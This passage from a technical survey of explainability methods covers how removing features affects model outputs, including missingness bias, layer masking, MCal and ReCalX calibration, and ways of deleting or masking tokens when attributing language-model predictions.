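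The Gaussian and copula estimators were usually the most accurate when the features were correlated, as expected with normal data. Separate regressions did well if they resembled the model being explained. Linear regressions were best for a linear model but did poorly when the model included products of features. With only 100 training cases, marginal draws became relatively more accurate because there were too few data to learn properly how the features depend on each other.

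The methods also differed in when they required computation. For one of the more complicated models, the Gaussian estimator took 37 minutes to explain the 250 predictions, nearly all of it spent running the model on about 16 million completed inputs. Two neural surrogates took about 7.5 and 14 hours to train but then explained all the predictions in about two seconds. The best separate regressions took 100 seconds in total. But separate regressions soon become impractical as features are added, because the number of sets doubles with each one.

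In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) tried to reduce the computation that separate regressions require by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on over 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples and predicts new cases in one run, without further training. To estimate $v(S)$, the analyst gives it the kept columns and the original model's outputs. The scores below, from real data, are the same kind of squared gap that Frye and colleagues measured, so lower is better.

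| Estimator | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| marginal draws | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 |
| variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 |
| separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| separate runs of TabPFN | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.144 |

Marginal draws did especially badly on the abalone data, where the measurements have an average correlation of 0.89. TabPFN had the best scores on the first two datasets. When the abalone data had one more feature, TabPFN took about 4 minutes and the autoencoder took nearly 12 hours, but TabPFN ran on a GPU and the autoencoder on a CPU.

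TabPFN did worse on the wine data than Olsen and Christensen suggest when they describe it as only slightly worse than the alternatives where it didn't win. Its score of 0.144 was almost the same as for marginal draws, and its best version reached only 0.129. The wine model was a random forest, whose output changes in steps, and TabPFN also did worse for such a model in their simulations. An analyst can partly guard against this by trying several estimators. The unavoidable spread in the output raises all their scores equally, so on a large enough test set the estimator with the lowest score has the smallest average error in $v(S)$.

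*ExplainerPFN* (2026) uses a pretrained network to estimate feature importance without access to the model being explained. This could help someone outside the company that owns the model, but it can't replace an audit of how the model handles new inputs.

As a shortcut, Olsen and Christensen also gave TabPFN, which can accept blank cells, the complete table of examples and left the removed features blank only in the case to be explained. On the smaller abalone dataset, one version scored 6.501, worse than the 1.137 it scored when it received only the kept columns. They suspect that its training had included few tables with entirely blank columns. When they blanked out features in the examples as well, the same version's score improved to 1.191.

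## Missingness bias and models trained to accept removed inputs

Olsen and Christensen suspected that TabPFN did badly with blank columns because its training had included so few of them. Most models have never trained on removed features, so they process a placeholder as if it were part of the input. This systematically skews their predictions, an effect that Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named *missingness bias* in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. In one of their examples, blacking out some small squares in a photograph of a flatworm led a standard image classifier to predict "crossword puzzle," "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling," depending on which squares were covered.

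An explanation based on those predictions could rate a square as strong evidence for "flatworm" just because covering it made the picture look more like a puzzle.

### Comparing class frequencies

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class with and without masking. If $p_k$ is the share of complete inputs for which the model predicts class $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of masked inputs, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

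$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

It is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. Suppose a model predicts "tumour" for half of all complete brain scans but for only a quarter of masked ones. Then the bias is

$$0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.5} + 0.75 \ln\frac{0.75}{0.5} = -0.173 + 0.304 = 0.131.$$

Jain and colleagues instead reported the entropy of the masked frequencies, which is low when the predictions are concentrated in a few classes. If predictions for complete inputs fall evenly across $K$ classes, the KL divergence equals $\ln K$ minus the entropy, so the two measures agree.

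Both measures miss errors that cancel. If masking changed as many predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumour," the bias would be zero.

A score above zero isn't always a fault, either. Suppose half the scans contain a tumour, which fills one of 16 patches and is equally likely to be in any of them, and an analyst covers eight patches at random. The tumour stays visible in a quarter of all scans. One in three of the remaining scans has a tumour under the mask, so the best guess for each is "healthy." A perfect model would therefore predict "tumour" for 25% of the masked scans, giving it a bias of 0.131. To reach zero, it would have to predict "tumour" for a third of the scans with no visible tumour.

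The clean frequencies are a better target for the model's average probabilities. The perfect model gives a probability of 1 for a quarter of the scans and ⅓ for the rest, which averages to ½, the same as for complete scans. Conditional removal always preserves this average, because the population mean of $v(S)$ equals the model's average output on complete inputs for any set $S$. A measure based on average probabilities would therefore not penalise a model for giving sensible probabilities when the evidence has been removed.

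### Mazes, crosswords and cartons

Lost evidence can't explain most of what Jain and colleagues found. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They removed 16-by-16-pixel squares, blacking them out for the ResNet and deleting them for the transformer.

When half the squares were removed at random, the ResNet's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was missing, they were largely unrelated to the original ones. The transformer mostly kept its predictions or switched to related classes, so the remaining squares still contained usable evidence. Filling the removed squares with other colours also biased the ResNet. Blurring caused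 less bias, but a person could still roughly make out what many images showed.

The transformer can work without the missing squares because it processes an image as a set of separate patches. It turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers use a mechanism called self-attention, which accepts any number of tokens, so an analyst can drop some of them. A convolutional network instead slides small filters across a continuous grid and needs a number at every point.

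Dropping tokens accounts for only part of the difference. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer too, it still had much less bias than the ResNet, though more than when they dropped the tokens.

They also computed LIME explanations of each image with eight different placeholder colours and compared the top-ranked patches. The ResNet's explanations agreed with one another barely more than random explanations did. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because its patches are removed by dropping tokens, which uses no placeholder colour.

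In a deletion test, Jain and colleagues removed the top patches for each network according to four rankings: the network's own explanation, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other type of network, and a random ranking. On the ResNet, all four changed the predictions about equally fast. On the transformer, its own explanation changed them fastest and the random ranking had little effect. The ResNet's explanations may still have had some value, because this test also blacked out patches, and missingness bias could have hidden real differences between the rankings.

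### Masking inside a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed a way to give convolutional networks something like dropped tokens, without retraining them. Their *layer masking* carries a map of the visible area through the network and does the following at each convolutional layer:

1. Set the hidden area to zero, then fill a narrow strip along its edge with the average of neighbouring visible values.
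2. Apply the layer's filters as usual.
3. Update the map, counting a position as visible if its filter covered at least one visible value.

The strip prevents a sharp edge that the network's edge-detecting filters would respond to. Near the end, where the network normally averages over the whole image, the method averages over only the visible positions.

When squares were masked at random, ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all amounts of masking, was 18% with black squares, 24% with grey squares and 58% with layer masking. When Balasubramanian and Feizi masked the most relevant areas first, average accuracy with black squares was 34%. They attribute the difference to the pattern, since scattered black squares look more like a crossword than a solid block does.

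The shape of a mask can also reveal what it covers. If an analyst covers a pair of sunglasses exactly, the outline still looks like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the object in each photograph, then cut the mask into four and moved each piece to the opposite corner. Of the masking methods compared, layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy with the object-shaped masks and the highest with the rearranged ones, which suggests that it made the network rely least on the outline. The mask's colour could also mislead the network, which often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse when the masks were black.

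LIME also did better with layer masking. Covering its 20 top-ranked squares reduced accuracy to 33%, compared with 61% when LIME had used grey squares and 70% when it had used black ones. The top-ranked areas also overlapped more with the object, but that is a good sign only if the network relies on the object rather than the background.

### Training with features missing

Another remedy is to hide random features during training, so that masked inputs resemble the training data. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the patches blacked out, its predictions became much more stable, and its own explanation now scored differently from a random one on the deletion test. Retraining hardly changed how the transformer behaved when they dropped tokens.

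Training on one kind of mask doesn't necessarily prepare a model for another. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet whose training included grey patches. It handled grey areas well, but still seemed to use the mask's outline for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths. Masks that follow an object's edges depend on the image, so they carry information that randomly placed squares don't.

The larger problem is that retraining produces a different model. In the running example, $f = x_1$ ignores feature 2. Suppose an engineer retrains it to predict the outcome, $x_1$ plus noise, with features missing at random. With both features present, the best prediction is still $x_1$. With only $x_2 = 1$ present, it is 0.8, so the new model has learned to use feature 2 as a stand-in for feature 1. Its Shapley values are $(0.6, 0.4)$, the same as conditional removal gives for $f$. The argument for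 surrogates applies here too, except that the retrained model learns from the true outcomes rather than from the original model's outputs, as a surrogate does.

Retraining with masked inputs can also change how a network behaves on complete inputs. Suppose a classifier recognises a tench mainly by the angler's hands. Retraining it with the hands often hidden would force it to learn what the fish looks like, and an explanation of the new network might highlight the fish. The engineer would then miss the flaw in the network already in use. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that findings about a retrained model may not hold for the original. This problem does not arise if the engineer trains with masking from the start and deploys that model, because the explanation then describes the deployed model.

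Some tree models already accept blanks. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, chooses a default branch for missing values at every split during training. If the training data contain no blanks, the choice has no basis in the data, and a patient with a blank glucose reading may end up on the high-risk branch by accident. If the data do contain blanks, the default branch is fitted to the patients who had them. A default branch fitted to the QDiabetes records, for example, would estimate the risk for untested patients, which isn't the same as the average risk over the readings this patient might have had.

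### Correcting the outputs with MCal

Sridhar and colleagues propose a much cheaper remedy called MCal. They leave the model frozen and adjust its *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. For a model with $m$ classes and logits $z$, the adjustment is

$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is an $m \times m$ matrix and $b$ is a list of $m$ numbers. To fit it, they take a complete input $x$, mask some features to get $x'$, and record the class $c(x)$ that the unmodified model predicts for the complete input. They then minimise the cross-entropy

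$$\mathcal{L}(W, b) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln P_{c(x)}\bigl(W f(x') + b\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $f(x')$ is the list of logits for the masked input and $P_k$ is the probability of class $k$ after the adjustment. With four classes there are only 20 numbers to fit, and their test runs took five seconds or less. With 1,000 classes there are about a million, so they suggest a penalty or a diagonal $W$ to prevent overfitting.

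Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, and the adjusted logits are linear in $W$ and $b$, so the loss is convex in $W$ and $b$ and every local minimum is a global one. This is weaker than Sridhar and colleagues' conclusion that training always converges to the same optimal solution. The solution is never unique, because adding the same number to every entry of $b$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. There may also be no minimum, because if an adjustment predicts every training case correctly, scaling up its logits always lowers the loss. A penalty on large values of $W$ and $b$ would fix both problems.

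Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B for exam questions and XGBoost for tables. They fitted a separate adjustment for each masking rate and averaged the bias over the rates. "Built-in support" means using attention masks to hide the removed parts from self-attention in the first two models, and leaving the removed values blank for XGBoost.

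| Data | Unmodified | Another replacement | Built-in support | Retrained | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.154 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.1700 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA questions | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.140 | 0.1520 | 0.0090 |
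| PhysioNet records | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer records | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.213 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart records | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.285 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on every dataset except brain MRI, where retraining did better. Built-in support for missing inputs helped surprisingly little on the image datasets, given Jain and colleagues' results. It roughly doubled the bias on one of the last two datasets and nearly tripled it on the other. XGBoost's default branches could explain the increase if the training data for those two datasets had no missing values.

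Small differences in the table mean little. According to the paper, the unmodified model and "another replacement" both fill gaps with the column average for the three sets of records, yet their scores differ by up to 0.042. The paper also reports results for temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number. This can't change the predicted class, so it should have left the bias unchanged, but on MedMCQA the reported figure rose from 0.189 to 0.781. MCal improves on the unmodified models by much more than 0.042, but its lead over retraining on the records is not much bigger than that.

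Retraining was also at a disadvantage because a single retrained model had to handle every masking rate, while MCal had a separate adjustment for each. When MCal used one adjustment for all rates, it typically did worse than retraining. The tumour example shows why the rate matters. If no tumour is visible, the probability of a hidden one is 1 in 3 with eight of the 16 patches covered, but only 1 in 17 with one covered.

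### What MCal's objective rewards

MCal can learn a sensible estimate even though its training target is still "tumour" when the mask hides the tumour. A healthy scan that produces the same logits has the target "healthy," and the adjustment can't distinguish the two. Its best output is therefore the share of scans with those logits that the model originally classified as tumours, which is ⅓ in the example with half the patches covered.

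The objective causes more trouble when the logits contain a faint clue to the original class. Suppose one hospital treats most of the tumour patients and prints a small label on its scans, and this label barely changes the original model's logits. When the tumour is hidden, the label still helps to predict the original class, so MCal can lower its loss by amplifying that small change. The explanation would then greatly overstate the label's effect on the original model.

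The target also leaves out the model's confidence. A complete scan with a 60% probability of "tumour" has the same target as one with 99%. If masking an irrelevant patch leaves the logits unchanged and MCal converts them into a probability near 100%, the patch seems to have lowered the probability by about 40 points. Applying MCal to the complete input as well removes this artefact, but then the explanation accounts for a prediction near 100% instead of the model's 60%. Using the model's full probabilities as the target would probably work better, and the loss would still be convex.

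A low bias score is also weak evidence that the adjusted outputs are right for individual inputs. At any minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each entry of $b$ is zero, so the average adjusted probability of each class over the masked training inputs equals that class's share of the clean predictions. The fit matches the overall frequencies almost by design, even if it assigns the classes to the wrong inputs. Accuracy is better evidence, and Sridhar and colleagues report that it was higher with MCal at every masking rate. This suggests that the logits often still contained useful information when the predicted class was wrong, as they argue in calling the bias superficial.

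They also report that MCal improves LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain MRI model. They measure *sufficiency*, which is how much the original class's score falls when only the top-ranked features remain, so a smaller fall is better. But MCal's training raises the original class's probability on masked inputs, so even a random ranking might score better after the adjustment. A comparison with random rankings would show how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

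### Calibrating confidence under masking

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often its predictions are correct, so that, for example, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% probability are correct. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that models often lose calibration when an explanation method masks their inputs. Their remedy, ReCalX, divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before converting them into probabilities. It uses a different temperature for each range of masking rates, fitted on masked examples with their true labels.

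For ResNet-50 with blacked-out areas, the largest calibration error at any masking rate fell from 0.418 to 0.013. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted only to complete images, reduced it to 0.181. For a vision transformer, the same scaling raised the error from 0.262 to 0.306, so a correction that works on complete inputs can worsen calibration on masked ones.

ReCalX doesn't change how the classes are ranked, so it has no effect on missingness bias as Sridhar and colleagues define it. A ResNet that classifies a masked flatworm as a crossword puzzle will still do so after ReCalX, though perhaps with less confidence.

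Decker and colleagues also show what calibration contributes to a global explanation. If $v(S)$ is the reduction in cross-entropy loss from knowing the features in $S$, compared with knowing none, then

$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S),$$

where $P_Y$ is the true class frequencies, $f_S$ is the model's output with only $S$ known, $I$ is mutual information and $\mathrm{CE}$ is the calibration error. Covert and colleagues had linked the loss to mutual information for the best possible model. This version needs only calibration under every mask, but the information is now what the model's output reveals about the label, which may be less than the features themselves reveal.

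The first term is zero only if the model outputs the true class frequencies when every feature is missing. A temperature can't always achieve that. Suppose 60% of scans contain tumours, but the model gives a blank scan a 10% probability of "tumour." Raising the temperature moves this towards 50% but never past it, whereas MCal's $b$ can move it to 60%. MCal's target is the frequencies of the model's own predictions, though, so if the model predicts tumours in 70% of complete scans, the target is 70%. That is reasonable for explaining the model, while ReCalX's use of true labels is better suited to learning which features help to predict the outcome.

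ReCalX did well in a test that removes the top-ranked features and trains new models without them. On a dataset of electricity prices, removing the three features ranked highest with ReCalX raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the top three without calibration. With ReCalX, explanations of image classifiers also changed less when Decker and colleagues altered the images slightly.

Their guarantee for explanations of single predictions is much weaker. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the average squared difference between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated model is at most twice the largest calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$. At 95% confidence, the second term alone is 4.9. The squared difference between two Shapley values for a predicted probability can never exceed 4, so the bound doesn't constrain them at that confidence level.

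## Removing a word or token from a text

Sridhar and colleagues removed words from medical exam questions by replacing each one with the string "UNKWORDS." They could have deleted the words instead, because a language model accepts text of any length. Most language models are transformers, so an analyst can drop tokens (words or pieces of words) from a text much as Jain and colleagues dropped patches from a photograph. But deleting a word from a sentence usually changes more than that word.

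### Five ways to remove "not"

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and an analyst wants to know how much the word "not" contributed to its classification of "The film was not good." An *embedding* is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.

| Method | What the model receives | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| deletion | "The film was good" | the text is shorter, "good" moves from fifth place to fourth, and the meaning is reversed |
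| mask or unknown token | a placeholder between "was" and "good" | length and positions stay the same, but the sentence has a visible gap |
| zero embedding | a list of zeros in place of the embedding of "not" | length and positions stay the same, but the zeros match no word |
| attention blocking | the full sentence, with "not" hidden from the other words | positions stay the same, and the other words get more attention |
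| averaging over likely words | "The film was very good," "The film was really good" and so on | length and grammar mostly survive, but each new word adds its own meaning |

Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" compares the review with its opposite, which is reasonable but different from leaving the reviewer's opinion unknown. Deletion can also leave a sentence unfinished, depending on the word. Without "not" the sentence is still normal, but without "good" it becomes "The film was not."

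Papers use "zero" to mean two things. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. In other papers, "zero" means token number zero in the model's vocabulary. In BERT, a language model from 2018, this is the padding token that fills up short texts. The padding token has its own embedding, so the two methods give the model different inputs.

Attention blocking changes the weights that determine how much each word draws on the others. Suppose the weights when the model processes "good" are 0.1 for "The," 0.2 for "film," 0.1 for "was," 0.4 for "not" and 0.2 for "good" itself. Blocking "not" sets its weight to zero and divides the rest by 0.6 so they add up to 1 again. The weight on "film" rises from 0.2 to 0.33.

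If attention from every other word to "not" is blocked in every layer, the result should be the same as deleting "not", except that the later words keep their original positions. Blocking it only at the final step leaves some of the information in place, because "good" already contains information from "not" from earlier layers. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which removes steps from a model's written reasoning, acknowledges that its calculation leaves out this effect on later steps.

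### No agreed placeholder

Studies of current language models use all of these methods. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention because deletion would shift positions and require retokenizing the text. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses mask tokens, partly because zeros and averages can add artificial signals to the input.

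Whether a mask token avoids that problem depends on the model's training. BERT was trained to predict hidden words, so its training inputs regularly contained mask tokens. Chat models are usually *autoregressive*, meaning they are trained to predict the next token from the preceding ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients in a model trained with masks. It notes that autoregressive models have no such baseline, since they were never trained to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

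*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tested how much the placeholder matters in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models. It compared attribution methods by replacing tokens with zero embeddings, then repeated the comparison with padding tokens. With padding tokens, a version of its own method had the best or joint-best average in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The method's ranking relative to the others held up for LLaMA and Qwen, but the paper doesn't claim the same for Gemma.

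It avoided tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text because these can act as *attention sinks*, which draw a lot of attention whatever the text says. But Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text token, so the test on Qwen used one anyway. *DeltaTrace* (2026) deliberately uses the end-of-sequence embedding to represent a removed token.

These results don't show how deletion, masking and attention blocking compare. The most useful evidence on that still comes from smaller models, mainly from 2018 to 2021.

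### Questions reduced to one word

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested whether deleting unimportant words leaves the important ones. Their method, *input reduction*, repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest importance score as long as the model's prediction stays the same.

One model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Nikola Tesla. When input reduction cut the question to "did," the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

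Feng and colleagues ran the procedure on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about an image (VQA), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI, to an average of about two words. When people saw the shortened questions, their scores fell from 81 to 32 on SQuAD and from 76 to 41 on VQA. When asked to choose between a reduced text and one with words deleted at random, people split almost evenly in most cases.

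Part of this may be sensible guessing, because the models still had the whole paragraph or image. The answer is easy to guess when a paragraph mentions only one use of Astor's money. But a model that is guessing should be less confident, and these models mostly weren't. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence on inputs unlike the training data.

This overconfidence can distort the results of attribution methods that delete many words at once. In a question about where the Denver Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, "Broncos" was the first word deleted, although the paragraph also said where the other team practised. The model may have ignored the word, which would make the word's low score correct. But the scores of other words were unstable. In another question, "advertisement" went from most important to least important after one supposedly unimportant word was deleted.

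Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to be uncertain about the reduced texts. On SQuAD, the average length of the reduced questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy on full questions didn't fall. The improvement was smaller on the other two tasks.

### Averaging over words that fit

Deleting a word can also make a text ungrammatical. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a classifier that labels any ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece" would change the label to negative because the remaining text is ungrammatical. Many words in positive reviews would therefore seem important, and many in negative reviews unimportant, regardless of what they mean.

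Their solution is conditional removal of one word at a time. They use BERT to propose words that could fill the gap, then average the classifier's output over these words, weighted by their probabilities. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) proposed much the same method. In one of its examples, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 97.9% probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 89.0%, which makes the comma look important. Replacing the comma with "a" instead gives 97.7%.

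Harbecke and Alt compared the resulting scores with those from deletion and found an average correlation of 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The last figure is unsurprising, since deleting a word often changes whether a sentence is grammatical. These correlations show that the two methods disagree, but not which is better, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that no general test of explanations exists.

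Kim and colleagues reported evidence that averaging is better. Across 500 explanations, words that people had tagged as neutral got a mean score of 0.053 with averaging and 0.175 with padding tokens. They also ran a deletion test, where lower scores are better, by replacing the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions. Averaging scored 0.497, the unknown token 0.517 and padding 0.528.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReAGent, a method that applies a similar idea to models that generate text. ReAGent replaces tokens in the prompt with plausible alternatives and measures the change in a quantity such as the probability of the next token.

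### Predictable words get almost no credit

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reproduced Kim and colleagues' result and then changed the test. When the test deleted the top-ranked words from film reviews instead of replacing them, scores based on deletion did better than scores based on averaging (0.424 against 0.473). When BERT replaced the words, averaging did better (0.492 against 0.507). Each method did better on the test that removed words in the same way as the method.

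They also removed the top-ranked 10% of words from every review and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% when deletion had ranked the words, to 76.2% when averaging had, and only to 89.2% when the words were chosen at random. A bigger fall suggests a better ranking. The difference between deletion and averaging was the only statistically significant one in six such comparisons, so it is weak evidence for deletion, but none of the six clearly favoured averaging.

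Averaging has a built-in limitation that helps to explain these results. Let $p$ be the probability that the language model gives to the original word, and let $m$ be the classifier's average output over all the other candidates. The word's score is then

$$f(x) - \bigl(p f(x) + (1-p)m\bigr) = (1-p)\bigl(f(x) - m\bigr).$$

Suppose the film classifier gives "The film was not good" a 5% probability of being positive, and an average of 95% when other candidates replace "not". If the language model assigns "not" a probability of 30%, the score is 0.7 × (5 − 95) = −63 percentage points. Raising the probability of "not" to 99% changes the score to −0.9 points, even though the classifier is unchanged.

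Pham and colleagues give the example "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff." BERT assigns "hot" a probability of 99.97% given the rest of the sentence, so by the formula above the score of "hot" can't exceed 0.03 percentage points. They measured scores in log odds and also found values near zero, which stayed near zero when they randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer. BERT predicted the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time on their three datasets, so the problem is common.

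Pham and colleagues call this a theoretical flaw. It is a flaw if the goal is to learn whether the classifier uses the word "hot," but a near-zero score can still be the correct conditional answer, as it is when an infiller puts the tench back. They suggest that averaging may work better for whole phrases.

Deleting a single word may not do much harm. Across three datasets, it lowered classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, and part of that drop must come from the lost information. LIME deletes about half the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When BERT filled the gaps, LIME's word rankings were slightly but consistently better in the tests with retraining, although they agreed no better with the words that people had highlighted. Realistic replacements may therefore matter more for methods that remove many words at once.

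### What a model never learned about masks

A common objection to using inputs unlike the training data is that no one can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was unusual. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this unconvincing for a single trained model. They argue that if an analyst replaces some words and the prediction changes, the replacement caused the change, and that a model trained on such altered text would be a different model.

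Their own argument concerns what people take an explanation to mean:

1. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data about the features.
2. On a kind of input that never occurs in those data, the model's response depends heavily on other things, such as the random numbers that set its initial weights and the *model prior*, meaning the tendencies it has before it learns the task.
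3. A score that uses this response partly reflects those things, which people don't expect.

Hase and colleagues call such explanations *socially misaligned*, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Removing the only word leaves just a mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data, so every explanation depends on the model's output for an input it wasn't trained to classify. Suppose two training runs both give "good" a 95% probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 20% and the other 80%. Removing "good" then lowers the probability by 75 points in one model and 15 in the other, even though both learned the same thing about the word.

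Each score correctly describes its own model, but the scores differ only because the models respond differently to a token that real users are unlikely to type. People could therefore easily misread the scores.

### Hase and colleagues' comparison

Hase and colleagues tested which replacements disrupt a model least. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on SNLI and on film reviews, then removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in five ways and measured accuracy. Because every method removed the same tokens, they attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the resulting text was.

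Mask tokens and attention blocking did best. The better of the two beat the next-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on film reviews. Kim and colleagues had refused to test the mask token because it never appears in a classifier's training. The mask token probably did well here because it appeared in both models' earlier training on general text.

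Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than attention blocking for RoBERTa on film reviews. Both methods leave the model with the same words, so the gap presumably arises because deletion shifts their positions.

Averaging over likely words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is surprising because exact conditional averages of accurate probabilities would give the best possible predictions from the remaining words. The likely reason is that the language model filled the gaps badly, especially when most of the sentence was missing. The result is evidence against this way of estimating the average, but not against conditional removal in principle.

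### Training on text with words removed

Hase and colleagues' main remedy is *Counterfactual Training*. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points. It raised accuracy on texts with tokens removed by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared.

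Counterfactual Training also changed which words seemed sufficient for a prediction. Hase and colleagues searched for sets of words, 5% to 50% of each text, that preserved a classifier's confidence. On SNLI, their best search found sets that made an ordinary classifier 1.7 points more confident than the full text did, much like Feng and colleagues' fragments. After Counterfactual Training, the best sets lowered confidence by 14.2 points.

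Hase and colleagues conclude that ordinary classifiers are easier to "explain" only because odd fragments that push their confidence to an extreme are easy to find. Their conclusion fits the evidence. However, Counterfactual Training has the same drawback as retraining an image classifier with masks, and few analysts could retrain a large chat model.

### Removing passages from a prompt

When a chat model answers from documents supplied in the prompt, users may want to know which passage led to a particular statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes sentences from the documents and measures how likely the model then is to produce its original response. The paper distinguishes this from finding passages that support the response. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, the method attributes the claim to that sentence even though the sentence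 doesn't support it.

ContextCite works as follows:

1. Save the model's response to the full prompt.
2. Delete a random set of sentences from the documents, with every possible set equally likely.
3. Calculate the probability $q$ that the model would give the saved response, and convert it to $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$.
4. Repeat with other sets, then fit a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences are present. Its weights are the scores.

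The fit uses Lasso, which suits cases where only a few sentences matter. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the documents had 98 sentences and 32 random deletions were enough. Deleting the sentences one at a time would have required 98 deletions.

ContextCite can also detect repeated information. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the number in step 3 falls by 4 only if both are missing. Deleting one sentence at a time gives each a score of zero. If every set of sentences is equally likely to be deleted and there is no Lasso penalty, ContextCite's linear model gives each a score of 2, which is its Banzhaf value.

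Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text, although a later "she" may lose the name it refers to. Deleting a single word is less likely to leave grammatical text. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) used yes-or-no questions about a passage to measure how far different language models agree on which parts of a prompt matter. The agreement score was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for words. The lower score for words could reflect real differences between the models or different reactions to broken sentences.

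*LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting punctuation and common function words consistently lowered language models' accuracy on exam questions and on a test of finding facts in long texts. Accuracy still dropped somewhat when another language model selected only deletions that it rated as harmless.

Scoring every word also takes far more computation. *TokenShapley* (2025) computes Shapley values for individual tokens by building on a fast exact method for models that predict from the most similar stored examples. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses deletions to learn how well each part of the attention mechanism indicates a token's influence. Later explanations can then use attention weights instead of new deletions.

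### When the model notices the gap

Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention that an analyst could instead replace a passage with a placeholder. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces words with a "redacted" label to preserve the sentence's grammar.

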